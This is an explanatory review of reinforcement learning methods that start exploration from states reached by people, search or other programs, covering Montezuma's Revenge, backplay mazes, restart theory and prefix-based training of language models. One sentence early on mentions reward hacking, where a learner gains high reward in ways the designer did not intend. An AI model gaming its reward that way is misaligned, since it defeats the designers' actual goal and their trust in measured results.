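# Starting exploration from human-reached states in games, robotics and language models

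## What does it mean to start exploration from a state a human reached?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. It attempts the task many times, receives a numerical score for what it does, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well. Every attempt usually begins in the same state, such as the first screen of a video game, a robot arm at rest, or the bare text of a mathematics problem. But some or all attempts can instead begin partway through, from a state that a person, a search procedure or another program has already reached, and the learner explores from there. Researchers have tried this on Atari games, simulated robots and, more recently, language models.

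### States, rewards and the first key

A *state* is the situation at one moment, described in enough detail to continue from it, and an *action* is one of the choices open to the learner there. The *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (Mu and Su, 2023) gives the standard definitions, in which a policy either specifies one action for each state or gives every action a probability. A *reward* is the number the learner receives after an action, and an *episode* is one attempt from beginning to end. The *start-state distribution* gives the probability that an episode begins in each state. In most games this distribution is trivial because every episode starts on the same screen. Exploring from scratch means keeping the distribution unchanged throughout training.

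The same terms apply to text generation. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one). The basic reward comes only at the end, and is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

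A reward like that is *sparse*, meaning it is zero except on success or at a few rare events. Designers can reward partial progress instead, but this often goes wrong. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot arm that must slide a ring onto a peg. If the reward measures how close the ring is to the bottom of the peg, the arm puts the ring down next to the peg and never learns to lift it over the top. Rewards for partial progress are also a common cause of reward hacking, where the learner gains high reward in a way the designer did not intend and would reject. Designers therefore have good reasons to keep the reward sparse, but then the learner has to stumble on success by itself.

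Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game in which the player explores a labyrinth of rooms, collecting keys and jewels, is the usual example of how hard it can be to reach a reward through random play. The first reward is a key in the first room. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) divide the route to the key into five parts: get down a ladder, get down a rope, get down a second ladder, jump over a skull, and get up a third ladder. A random player must complete all five, so the probabilities multiply. If each part succeeded one time in ten (an invented figure), the whole sequence would succeed one time in 100,000. Salimans and Chen report that random play in the real game earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

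*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) gives two details that help explain the number. The program chooses among 18 actions every four frames, and the game has no penalty for standing still, so nothing forces a random player to leave its corner. A human newcomer has a large advantage because they already know what ladders are for, so they press only up and down when they are on one.

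OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), the blog post that announced Salimans and Chen's work, distinguishes the exploration problem of finding the key from the learning problem of remembering how to get it. It concludes that exploration is the harder of the two for games of this type.

Language models face the same difficulty. A common training method has the model attempt a problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. This happens often. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved fewer than half of a standard set of mathematics problems when given 32 attempts at each.

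### Borrowing the place, leaving the actions free

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states, often with the actions, from someone or something doing the task. To *reset* an environment is to put it into a chosen state, for example by loading a saved game. A *demonstration reset* starts an episode in a state taken from a demonstration. The learner then chooses its own actions and learns only from the reward.

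In Montezuma's Revenge, Salimans and Chen first started their agent one jump away from the key. Once it could make the jump consistently, they moved the starting point back to halfway up the ladder, then to the far side of the skull, then to the rope. A schedule that starts near the goal and works back towards the beginning is called a *reverse curriculum*. It is called *backplay* when the starting points are the states of one demonstration, taken from last to first.

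Imitation uses the same recording differently. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the learner adjusts its policy until it would choose the demonstrator's action in each recorded state, and that action is correct by definition. A demonstration reset starts the learner in a state the demonstrator reached, without using what the demonstrator did next. As Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Backplay*, their method can therefore work from the states alone, whereas imitation needs states and actions.

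Their maze experiment makes a good short example. Resnick and colleagues generated mazes on a 24-by-24 grid and recorded a route through each. In one set the routes ran ten steps longer than necessary. Behaviour cloning learned to reproduce the recorded routes perfectly, and the researchers had immense difficulty getting it to do any better than that. The backplay agent began near the exit and then further and further back, paying a small penalty for every step, and it was free to try passages that the recorded route had gone past. It ended within five steps of the shortest path on 99 per cent of the mazes, which makes it at least five steps better than the recording it trained on. (The recordings in this case came from a search algorithm with some random moves mixed in, not from a person.)

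The training update also has to keep place and action separate. Salimans and Chen's network has a memory, so before each episode they replay a short stretch of the demonstration to fill it, then mask those steps out of the training data. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the equivalent for language models with a method called PrefixRL. The model receives a *prefix*, the opening part of a written solution, and must finish the solution. The update uses only what the model writes after the prefix.

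A demonstration reset still depends on the demonstrator. The recording determines which states the learner sees early in training. In Salimans and Chen's version, the starting point also moves back only when at least 20 per cent of attempts match or beat the demonstrator's score on the rest of the game. Some systems, as OpenAI notes, combine resets with imitation, so their results can't be credited to the resets alone. Hosu and Rebedea, in the same paper, also proposed a separate imitation method without resets, which puts recorded human moves into the memory from which the agent trains.

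### Who, or what, reached the state

None of this requires a human demonstrator, and much of the research didn't use one. The start states in the literature come from four kinds of sources.

People are the most direct source of these states. Hosu and Rebedea saved 100 checkpoints for each game from a human player's sessions. Salimans and Chen recorded their own play, using a tool that let them run the game backwards and undo mistakes. Their recording, the best-known human demonstration in this field, is therefore a human path with the errors removed. It scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. They describe themselves as novices who could not have reached that score without the tool, and expert players score more than ten times as much. For language models, the nearest counterpart is the method of Qu and colleagues, who take prefixes from solutions written by people or another trusted source.

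The learner's own search can also supply the states. Go-Explore is a family of algorithms that keeps an archive of visited states. In the original version (*Go-Explore*, 2019), the archive at first holds only the ordinary starting state. The algorithm picks a state from the archive, returns to it (an *archive restart*), explores from there, and stores any new kinds of state it finds. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) take demonstrations for a later training phase from the algorithm's own best runs, instead of using the usual human demonstrations. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) describe a related method for language models in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*. They send a model back to a step in its own failed attempt and have it continue from there several times.

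In Florensa and colleagues' method, a person supplies one state in which the task is already done, such as a key in its keyhole, and no recording is needed. The program takes short random walks from that state and trains the learner from the states they reach. It keeps the states from which the learner succeeds sometimes but not always, and starts new random walks from those.

The remaining source is another program. Setlur and colleagues mostly sample solutions from the base model, the one they are about to train, until they get a correct one, and then cut prefixes from it. They also show that prefixes from one model family can help train a model from another. Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, use human feedback data, but they define the texts to which they reset as samples from a language model. People only said which of two texts they preferred.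 Resnick and colleagues also relied on programs. They used a search algorithm for their mazes and, for their other test, the four-player bombing game Pommerman, a programmed agent that had won a competition.

Human-reached and machine-reached states are easy to confuse, because Resnick and colleagues call the routes from their search algorithm "demonstrations", the same word Salimans and Chen use for a recording of their own play. Go-Explore's scores and most of the gains from PrefixRL are evidence about machine-reached states. They show that restarting partway can work, but not what happens when the states come from a person, and there are reasons to expect differences. A person avoids whole regions of a game that random search will fill with checkpoints. A model could already produce any solution sampled from it, however rarely, but it may not be able to produce one written by a mathematician.

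### What the methods need

The main requirement is an environment that can be put into a chosen state. This is easy with an emulator. Each of Hosu and Rebedea's checkpoints is a copy of the Atari console's memory, and loading it puts the game back exactly where it was. Ecoffet and colleagues note that a programmer can save and restore the inner state of any simulator. A robot in a real kitchen has no such save and restore function.

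The great practical advantage of imitation is that it does not need resets. OpenAI cites an agent that learned Montezuma's Revenge by imitation from a YouTube video. A video shows the game but does not contain the console's memory, so a learner cannot load a state from it. The random walks of Florensa and colleagues require resets and also require that the learner can get from the goal to the start states and back, which rules out tasks where things break.

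Methods that start from a recording also need one that reaches a worthwhile state and passes through states the learner will need. The recording need not be optimal; Resnick and colleagues ask only for a "good enough" trajectory. They give the example of a task that begins at a random leaf of a branching tree and ends at the root. A single recorded path lies entirely in one half of the tree, so it doesn't help a learner that starts in the other half.

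Text easily meets the first requirement. Chang and colleagues explain that resetting a language model means feeding it a partial sentence along with the prompt. The text is the whole state, so there is nothing else to restore. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) similarly describes producing a prefix as a pure string operation on a known solution. This holds only while the text is the whole state. A model that edits files or operates a website changes things outside its context, and pasting in the transcript does not restore those changes.

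Some work with prefixes uses resets only in a loose sense. *Off-Context GRPO* puts the partial solution in the prompt and tells the model to write a full solution in its own words, without copying or paraphrasing. The model therefore starts from the beginning with a hint rather than continuing from the middle of a solution, though the two can look alike in a summary of results.

### Where the idea came from

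The theory came first. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) assumed that the learner could start from states drawn from a *restart distribution* chosen by the designer. Write D for the task's own start-state distribution, μ for the restart distribution, and V(s) for a policy's expected reward from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The goal is a high average of V over states drawn from D, but Kakade and Langford proposed training on the average over μ instead. They argued that a μ spread fairly evenly over the states can remove the need for explicit exploration.

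A fully optimal policy maximises the average under both μ and D, but the best policy within a restricted class may do well under μ and badly under D. Access to a restart distribution is a considerably weaker assumption than full knowledge of how the environment works, but a much stronger one than ordinary experience, in which the learner follows a single path and can never go back.

They did not give a practical way to choose μ, as Florensa and colleagues later remarked. One answer was Hosu and Rebedea's human checkpoint replay of 2016, which started episodes from states a person had reached. Each time an episode ended, their program loaded one of the 100 checkpoints at random. They also tested from the checkpoints, so we cannot tell from their scores whether the agent could play from the opening screen. In 2017, Florensa and colleagues followed with start states that adapt to the learner's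 current ability.

In 2018 two groups trained agents from starting points that moved backwards through a single demonstration. OpenAI published Salimans and Chen's post on 4 July, and Resnick and colleagues describe their method, backplay, as independent and concurrent. The methods differ mainly in how they schedule the starting point. Resnick and colleagues fixed the schedule in advance, while Salimans and Chen moved the starting point according to the agent's success rate, which they found crucial on Montezuma's Revenge.

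Xi and colleagues applied the reverse curriculum to written reasoning in 2024, citing both Kakade and Langford and Salimans and Chen. Samanta and colleagues build on the algorithm from Kakade and Langford's 2002 paper. They ask what a learner gains by restarting only from states where a better action was available, instead of from random states among those it visits.

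## Why does starting part-way make a rare reward learnable?

Salimans and Chen explain the effect with a toy problem called the blind cliff walk, which Schaul and colleagues devised in 2015. An agent starts at one end of a row of N states. In each state, one of its two actions moves it to the next state, and the other sends it over the cliff and back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. Nothing the agent learns in one state carries over to another, so it has to learn the correct action separately for each of the N states.

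### Twenty steps along a cliff

An agent that picks actions at random gets past one state half the time, past two states a quarter of the time, and past all N with probability 1/2^N. It therefore needs about 2^N attempts to get its first reward, or 1,048,576 when N = 20. Every attempt before that scores zero, even if it failed at the last state, so the agent learns nothing from getting close.

Suppose someone has recorded a successful walk. The agent starts one step from the end, where a random choice is right half the time, so it soon collects a reward and learns that action. The starting point then moves back one state, and the agent has to find only one new action before repeating what it has already learned. This holds however long the cliff is. Salimans and Chen estimate that the method takes about N steps for each of the N states, or N² in total, which is 400 steps for N = 20. If the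 cliff is twice as long, the method takes about 1,600 steps, while random exploration from the beginning takes about a trillion attempts.

They also measured how many steps a standard policy-gradient learner needed to solve the walk with 95 per cent probability, over 20 random seeds. The number of steps grew exponentially with N when the learner started from the ordinary start, and quadratically when it started from demonstration states.

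Confusingly, Salimans and Chen write in their blog post that the effort of learning from the demonstration is linear in N. They don't explain the difference, but it probably arises because attempts and steps grow at different rates. An ideal agent that never forgets an action once it has led to a reward needs two attempts per state on average, so 40 attempts for N = 20, which is linear in N. But the attempts get longer as the starting point moves back, because the agent must walk to the end to collect its reward. From k steps away, it falls once on average, which takes one step, and then succeeds, which takes k steps. Adding up k + 1 for every k from 1 to 20 gives 230 steps, and this sum grows with N².

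A real learner needs more than that because its policy stays partly random during training. If it gets each of the 19 later actions right 95 per cent of the time, it completes all of them on only 38 per cent of attempts, so a correct new action often goes unrewarded.

Learning from scratch takes exponentially many attempts because the agent explores at random. Policy gradients and Q-learning, the standard methods at the time, explored this way. An agent that kept a list of the fatal action in each state would fall at most once per state, so it would reach the end after at most 20 falls. Such a list is easy to keep for 20 states but impossible to keep for every screen of a video game.

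The problem can also arise without a cliff. Kakade and Langford use a line of n states in which two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right, towards the goal. A random agent needs 3(2^n − n − 1) steps on average to reach the goal, or about 10^15 for n = 50. Until a policy-gradient learner gets there, it estimates that no small change in its behaviour would affect the reward. This estimate is nearly correct, because the true effect is tiny, but it gives the learner no direction in which to improve.

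Learning can even make an agent visit a state it needs to learn about less often. In another of their examples, an agent begins by spending 20 per cent of its time in such a state. As its behaviour elsewhere improves, that share falls to one part in ten million, and the agent's reward stays flat for a very long time. An agent that occasionally restarted in the neglected state would avoid this problem.

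### From a line to a graph

Resnick and colleagues proved a similar result for backplay in a less artificial setting. The agent moves between the nodes of a connected graph, paying 1 for each step, until it reaches a goal node. Their theorem has three quantities:

- M is the diameter of the graph, here the greatest number of steps that can separate the agent from the goal.
- α is the probability that the agent's next step takes it closer to the goal.
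- m is the number of steps by which the starting point moves back at each stage of backplay.

The number of samples needed is then

with backplay: O((M²/m) α^(−m))

from the ordinary start: Ω(M α^(−M/2))

where O marks a ceiling and Ω a floor, both up to a constant factor. The reasoning is much as on the cliff. From m steps away the agent walks straight to the goal with probability at least α^m, so it needs about α^(−m) attempts, each at most M steps long, to get a reward. There are M/m such stages. The length of the task enters only as a square, and the exponent contains the size of one stage. Without backplay, the exponent contains half the length of the task.

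For M = 20 and α = 1/4, ignoring the constants, the formulas give 1,600 for backplay that moves the start back one step at a time and about 21 million for the ordinary start. Moving back five steps at a time raises the backplay figure to about 82,000, and moving back ten at a time raises it to 42 million, about twice the figure for the ordinary start.

Resnick and colleagues also analysed a learner that starts each attempt from a random state of the demonstration, with no schedule. The amount of training it needs is O(M³ α^(−1)), M times as much as single-step backplay (32,000 in the same example), because many attempts begin too far from the goal to produce a reward. But M³ is still polynomial, so on this analysis most of the saving comes from starting at demonstration states, and working through them in order reduces training by a further factor of M.

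The theorem assumes that all states at the same distance from the goal are equally good for the current policy. It also assumes that the agent's distance from the goal behaves approximately like a Markov chain, meaning that the chance of getting closer depends only on the current distance, not on how the agent got there. Resnick and colleagues call these assumptions "relatively strong". The assumptions fail in most mazes, where one cell three steps from the exit may lie in a straight corridor and another beside the entrance to a dead end.

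The exponential floor also needs α to be well below one half. An agent that steps towards the goal half the time and away from it half the time takes an ordinary random walk, which covers a distance of M in roughly M² steps without any help. The number of steps grows exponentially when random actions tend to lead away from the goal, as they do on Kakade and Langford's line. Finally, the proof assumes that the agent never forgets a state once it has learned it. The theorem explains where the saving comes from but can't predict its size in a particular game.

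### Which states are worth starting from

Both results so far assume a demonstration that leads to the goal. Kakade and Langford have a more general guarantee, which covers any restart distribution μ, good or bad. They bound how much worse the learned policy is than an optimal one when both begin at the task's ordinary start:

loss ≤ ε/(1 − γ)² × the largest value of d(s)/μ(s) over all states s

Here d(s) is the fraction of time an optimal policy spends in state s, with later steps weighted less, and μ(s) is the probability of restarting there. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. The term ε is an upper bound on how much the learned policy could still gain, on average, by choosing better actions in the states it visits from the restarts. The largest ratio d(s)/μ(s) over all states is the *mismatch coefficient*.

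Suppose a game has 1,000 states and an optimal policy spends 1 per cent of its time in each of 100 of them. If the learner restarts evenly from those 100 states, the coefficient is 1. If it restarts evenly from all 1,000, the coefficient is 10, so the bound on the loss is ten times weaker. If it restarts from only 99 of the 100, μ(s) is zero for a state the policy visits, so the coefficient is infinite and the guarantee disappears. Spreading a tenth of those restarts evenly over all 1,000 states brings the coefficient down to about 100.

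This is why human states help only when they are good ones. A competent player passes through many of the states an optimal policy would visit, so the learner wastes few restarts on others. If a player takes a route that no optimal policy would take, d(s) is zero in the states along it, and practicing there doesn't lower the ratio anywhere else. Kakade and Langford suggested choosing μ from prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go, which a recording of a good player can provide.

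A tighter version of the bound replaces μ(s) with the share of time the learner spends in s after starting from μ. On the cliff, a random agent from the ordinary start almost never reaches the last state, while an optimal agent passes through it on every walk, so the ratio is very large. Restarting from the demonstration brings the ratio close to 1. The tighter version also explains how a learner can become good in states that no recording contains, as long as it often reaches them from a restart.

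Their algorithm stops after at most 72R²/ε² policy updates, where R is the largest possible reward, whatever the restart distribution μ. A poor choice of μ may therefore not slow training. The algorithm can finish within the bound with a policy that can barely be improved on the states it trained on but still performs poorly from the real starting point. The only way to detect this is to test the policy from that starting point.

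The branching tree that Resnick and colleagues describe, with random starting leaves, is an extreme case of missing states. A tree ten levels deep has 1,024 leaves and 2,047 nodes, and one demonstration passes through 11 of those nodes. Averaged over all leaves, a route to the root shares about one node with the demonstration, apart from the root itself. Resnick and colleagues conclude that one demonstration gives no gain on average. More demonstrations would help if they came from varied starting points. A network that generalises would also help, because a learner that learns to "go towards the root" in one half of the tree can do the same in the other half, but their theorem doesn't cover that case.

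### The same argument for written solutions

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) applies the cliff-walk argument to language models. If a solution has n steps and the model gets each right with probability p, it completes the whole solution with probability p^n. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts. If the model sees everything except the last step, it succeeds with probability p. Hiding one more step at a time then replaces one hard search with n easy ones. The paper's training method, AdaBack, shortens the visible part of each solution as the model's success rate rises.

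One test of the idea uses an artificial task. The model receives L random bits and must write L pairs of bits. The first bit of each pair is free. The second must be the parity of three bits: the matching input bit, the free bit just written and the last bit of the previous pair. (Parity is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1.) The answer is correct only if every pair is correct. A model that guesses succeeds with probability 2^(−L), or one in 65,536 for L = 16. If it starts with all but the final pair already written correctly, its chance is about one half.

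Fine-tuning on complete solutions doesn't solve this problem, because a network has trouble identifying a three-bit parity from a few examples. Amani and colleagues argue that the partial solution also makes the rule easier to find. The model writes the last pair several times from the same prefix, sometimes choosing 0 for the free bit and sometimes 1. When the free bit changes, the correct second bit flips and everything else stays the same, so the model can learn that the free bit matters. This benefit comes from returning to the same place and adds to the benefit of being close to the reward.

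In the experiment, Amani and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on 1,024 examples with L = 16. AdaBack learned the task in under 700 iterations. Fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning stayed at a reward of 0.1, which is the credit for writing the right number of bits. Xi and colleagues' reverse curriculum, which trains evenly across all the cutting points, reached 0.8 only after more than 16,000 iterations. The gap resembles the extra factor of M that Resnick and colleagues found for random starts. Amani and colleagues say their mathematical argument is simplified, since the real difficulty depends on the model.

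Training on partly solved problems needn't conflict with doing well on full ones. PrefixRL maximises the reward on full problems plus the reward on prefixed ones, and Setlur and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this sum also maximises the reward on full problems alone. They assume that every prefix comes from a correct solution and that the solutions are *realizable*, meaning that some policy the model could learn would write all of them with certainty. That policy would get the maximum reward on both kinds of problem, so any policy that maximises the sum must do the same.

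The result concerns the best possible policy and leaves open whether training will find it. It also assumes realizability, which is more plausible when the model sampled the solutions itself than when a mathematician wrote them. Another of their bounds limits how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. Part of that bound also depends on the source of the solutions, because it grows with the divergence between the base model and the policy that wrote them, a measure of how much the two differ. If the solutions come from sampling the base model up to R times per problem, the divergence is at most of order log R, so a thousandfold increase in R adds only a modest constant to this limit. There is no such limit for solutions that the base model would hardly ever write.

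Setlur and colleagues also prove that, for some base model and some reward, PrefixRL beats standard reinforcement learning by at least 1 − TN·e^(−H), where H is the length of a response in tokens, T is the number of updates and N is the number of samples per update. The reward lies between 0 and 1, so a gap close to 1 means that PrefixRL nearly always succeeds and standard training nearly always fails. For H = 50, standard training would need on the order of 10^21 samples to close the gap. PrefixRL does better for the same reason as in the cliff walk, because the learner masters the longest prefixes first and works backwards. A trained language model usually gives a correct next token a probability well above chance, so real problems should be less extreme than this worst case.

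How many samples a curriculum saves depends on how evenly the difficulty is spread across its stages. In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that a curriculum saves samples if and only if its stages together need fewer than learning the target directly. If the direct route takes ten billion samples, ten stages of ten samples each would take only a hundred. But if one of those stages takes a billion, the curriculum reduces the total only by a factor of about ten, because that stage accounts for nearly all the samples.

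Some evidence suggests that difficulty is spread unevenly through real problems. Setlur and colleagues measured a base model's success rate on five hard mathematics problems, giving it longer and longer prefixes of a solution. The success rate stayed near zero until the prefix included a key step, such as the choice of a particular lemma, and then jumped. On problems like these, no schedule of cutting points can divide the hard part into easy pieces, because after practising everything that follows the key step, the model must still learn to produce that step itself.

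A supplied solution isn't always necessary either. In *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, Rege (2026) considers a model with one hidden correct path of H tokens. The model slightly prefers the right token at each step on the path and chooses at random off it. The learner has to identify the path. If every query starts from the beginning, then with two possible tokens, a 60 per cent preference for the right one and H = 50, Rege's bound requires about 25 billion complete responses. Seeing the model's full next-token probabilities along each response doesn't reduce the bound. A learner that can return to a prefix it has already built and repeatedly sample the next token there finds the path with 90 per cent probability from about 15,600 single-token samples. No human is involved, but the learner can follow the model's slight preference, which the agent in the cliff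 walk doesn't have.

### When good coverage is not enough

The term ε in Kakade and Langford's bound contains an implicit and demanding assumption that the learner can find a nearly best improvement whenever one exists. Later theory expressed this as *policy completeness*, which means that for every policy the learner can represent, it can also represent the policy that takes the best action in each state, assuming the original policy is followed afterwards. With policy completeness and good coverage of the states, the learner needs only polynomially many samples. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) proved in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that without policy completeness, if the learner cannot represent an optimal policy, no algorithm can reliably find the best policy it can represent without exponentially many samples in the worst case, even from a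 restart distribution with good coverage. They also showed that without policy completeness, two standard algorithms, including Kakade and Langford's, can fail even when the learner can represent an optimal policy.

They left open whether a better algorithm would succeed in this last case. In *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, Li (2026) showed that no algorithm can, using a proof obtained with GPT 5.6 Pro. The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps H, even when no policy visits any state more than four times as often as the restarts do. If the restarts also cover everywhere a single action can lead from any state, the number grows exponentially in √H instead.

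Li's counterexample shows how working backwards can fail. The task has two actions at each step and one correct sequence. Restarts in the second half land in good and bad states equally often, and no action from there affects the reward, so a reverse curriculum, which starts near the end, learns nothing there to build on. Restarts in the first half land in a mixture of four kinds of state, which the learner can't tell apart because it almost never sees the same observation twice. From this mixture, every sequence of actions appears to earn the same reward except the one that is correct all the way to the end.

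This learner could learn the task from a clean demonstration. If it started only from the good states at the halfway point, the right action would lead to a reward of one half and the wrong one to nothing, and it could then work backwards in the usual way. In this problem, at least, a narrow set of states from a competent player is more useful than a broad set that covers everything.

*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) studies a learner that is given no restart distribution but can return to any state it has already seen. It can take the same action from the same state many times and average the results, which lets it estimate the value of actions under much weaker assumptions than learners without resets are known to need. The paper's most general algorithm requires too much computation to be practical, and a more efficient one needs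 stronger assumptions. The benefit also depends on learning values, since Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that the same kind of access is not enough for methods that search directly among policies.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many interactions a learner needs when it restarts from an expert's states. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program is given an expert's behaviour but no reward, and tries to infer a reward that would explain the behaviour. The usual method solves a full reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward, which in the worst case takes on the order of A^T interactions, where A is the number of actions and T is the length of the task. Starting the learner from states the expert visited reduces the interactions needed per round to a polynomial number that grows with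 T³A².

The drawback is that small errors can compound. The learner trains on the expert's states, but when it acts alone, an early mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went. With an average error of e per step over T steps, the final policy can fall short of the expert by as much as eT², and Swamy and colleagues prove that this bound is tight. The slower traditional method has a bound of eT. For an error of 0.001 over 100 steps, the two bounds are 10 and 0.1.

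Their remedy is to start each attempt from an expert state with a fixed probability, and otherwise from the ordinary beginning. They tested this on five simulated control tasks, each with 25 demonstrations from trained programs that served as the experts. The mixed method found good policies faster than the traditional one on four of the tasks. The best mixture depended on the task. For learning to walk and run, an even split worked better than expert states alone, perhaps because the learner also had to practise getting up to speed from a standstill. In large mazes, where the main difficulty is finding the way, starting every attempt from an expert state worked best.

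## How have game-playing agents learned from human game states?

Most of the assumptions behind the cliff walk don't hold in real games. An agent playing Montezuma's Revenge sees only the screen, forgets some of what it has learned, and almost never arrives in exactly the state the demonstrator reached. Salimans and Chen designed their training procedure, often called the *backward algorithm*, to handle these problems.

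### The backward algorithm

The procedure runs many copies of the game in parallel. A program called a worker plays each copy with the current policy, and a central optimizer collects the results and updates the policy. The optimizer also keeps a *reset point*, a time step in the demonstration, which begins at the very end. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Each worker picks a starting step at random from a small window, which runs from D steps before the reset point up to the reset point itself.
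2. The worker loads the saved game state from that step. It also feeds the K preceding steps of the demonstration into the network's memory.
3. The policy takes over and plays until the episode ends.
4. The worker compares the points scored since the starting step with the points the demonstrator scored from the same step onwards. A tie counts as a success.
5. The optimizer updates the policy, leaving out the K replayed steps. If at least 20 per cent of the finished episodes were successes, it also moves the reset point back by a fixed amount.

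Training ends when the reset point reaches the beginning of the game, where the agent no longer needs the recording.

The window lets workers start from somewhat different states. The comparison with the demonstrator is used only to decide when the reset point moves, so the policy is not penalized for reaching the same score by a different route.

A threshold of 20 per cent becomes harder to meet as the starting point moves back, because the agent has to survive for longer. The finished agent plays for about 12 minutes, which is 10,800 choices if it acts 15 times a second, a typical rate for Atari agents. Ignoring spare lives, it gets through on one attempt in five only if it makes a fatal mistake no more than once in about 6,700 choices. An agent that acts too randomly therefore never matches the demonstrator's score when it starts early in the game, while one that acts too predictably stops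 trying alternatives and stops learning. Salimans and Chen had to carefully tune the bonus that keeps the policy random, along with the learning rate and the scaling of rewards.

### What the Montezuma run achieved

Training used 1,024 workers on 128 graphics processors for two weeks and took about 50 billion frames. If those are the console's own frames, at 60 a second, the agent played for about 26 years to learn a 15-minute game. Starting from the demonstration removes most of the exploration, but the remaining learning can still take a great deal of computation.

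The agent scored 74,500 points, 3,000 more than the demonstration. Much of its play followed the recording, but it picked up extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which its makers hadn't known about. In their comparison, the best earlier score was 41,098, from the agent that imitated a YouTube video, and the best score without demonstrations was 6,600.

These comparisons are rough because the game itself has no randomness and researchers add different amounts of noise when they test. The agent's average fell to about 10,000 when the test randomly repeated its actions. Salimans and Chen also found that they needed a much larger network than was usual for Atari, so the resets alone don't explain the margin over imitation. Training was too expensive for them to measure how consistent the method was, but they report in their blog post that results varied substantially between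 runs and that some runs on Montezuma's Revenge failed to converge.

The method worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, where Salimans and Chen found no settings that could train the agent through the full curriculum. One difficulty is that the agent cannot retrace the recording exactly, because its actions are partly random and it acts at a different rate from the recording. When it starts from an earlier point, it therefore reaches slightly different versions of the later states it has practised, and it has to treat them as the same. This problem doesn't arise in the cliff walk, where every walk passes through identical states. Salimans and Chen also suspect that the pictures in these two games are harder to interpret. They had trouble playing both games themselves from the shrunken screen that the agent sees, and larger networks helped somewhat.

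### Moving the start on a timetable

Backplay, the method of Resnick and colleagues, moves the agent's starting point backward through a recording on a fixed schedule. In the maze experiment, the agent started zero to three steps from the end of the recording for the first 350 epochs, each of which was 102,400 moves. It then started 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63 steps from the end, for 350 epochs each. From epoch 1,750 it always began at the true start.

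These windows double in length, which could make learning much harder because, in theory, the exploration needed grows exponentially with the size of each backward step. But the agent draws its starting points evenly from the whole window, so some attempts begin only a step or two beyond what it has already mastered. It can probably learn from those first and then from points further back.

Salimans and Chen found an adjustable schedule crucial on Montezuma's Revenge. Resnick and colleagues also tried one, which worked but took too long. They concluded that the agent doesn't need a high success rate before the window moves, which is consistent with the 20 per cent threshold that Salimans and Chen used.

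The tasks also differ in length. Resnick and colleagues' longest games last 800 steps, so a researcher can guess a reasonable timetable for a handful of windows. A 15-minute recording probably contains some passages that take far longer to learn than others, and a timetable slow enough for the hardest passage would waste time on the rest. If the timetable has to be guessed, a slow one is safer, because Backplay performed badly when the windows advanced too quickly, whereas keeping a window too long only slowed training.

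### Mazes and bombs

To test whether the order of the starting points matters, Resnick and colleagues compared backplay with *uniform* sampling, in which each attempt starts from a random state in the recording. They also included Florensa and colleagues' random-walk curriculum and training from the ordinary start. The table gives the results on 100 mazes after 2,000 epochs.

| Where attempts start | Recorded routes in this set of mazes | Mazes with shortest path found | Mazes within five steps of shortest | Average extra steps |
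|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start | All sets | 0% | 0% | none measured |
| Anywhere in the recording | Shortest possible | 27% | 91% | 8.3 |
| Anywhere in the recording | 5 steps too long | 51% | 98% | 2.0 |
| Anywhere in the recording | 10 steps too long | 49% | 98% | 2.0 |
| Random walks from the exit | Shortest possible | 20% | 51% | 63.4 |
| Random walks from the exit | 5 steps too long | 48% | 77% | 25.4 |
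| Random walks from the exit | 10 steps too long | 49% | 69% | 39.8 |
| Backplay | Shortest possible | 31% | 100% | 0.6 |
| Backplay | 5 steps too long | 37% | 94% | 7.9 |
| Backplay | 10 steps too long | 54% | 99% | 0.4 |

Training from the ordinary start achieved nothing, even though the agent lost 0.03 points for every step and gained one point at the exit. When it started from recorded states, the agent learned to solve nearly every maze, with or without a schedule. Starting from states reached by random walks worked less well, probably because many of the walks entered dead ends that no sensible route would include.

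The apparent benefit of poor recordings in this table is probably an artefact. Resnick and colleagues kept the recorded routes equally long in all three sets, so the mazes with ten wasted steps have shorter true solutions and are easier to solve perfectly. The table also makes the methods compared with backplay look stronger, because it gives their best runs. In the learning curves for mazes with optimal recordings, which cover five runs, backplay reached a high success rate by epoch 1,800 and uniform sampling only around epoch 3,000. So the schedule saved time in the mazes but wasn't necessary for success. None of the methods learned to solve mazes outside the training set.

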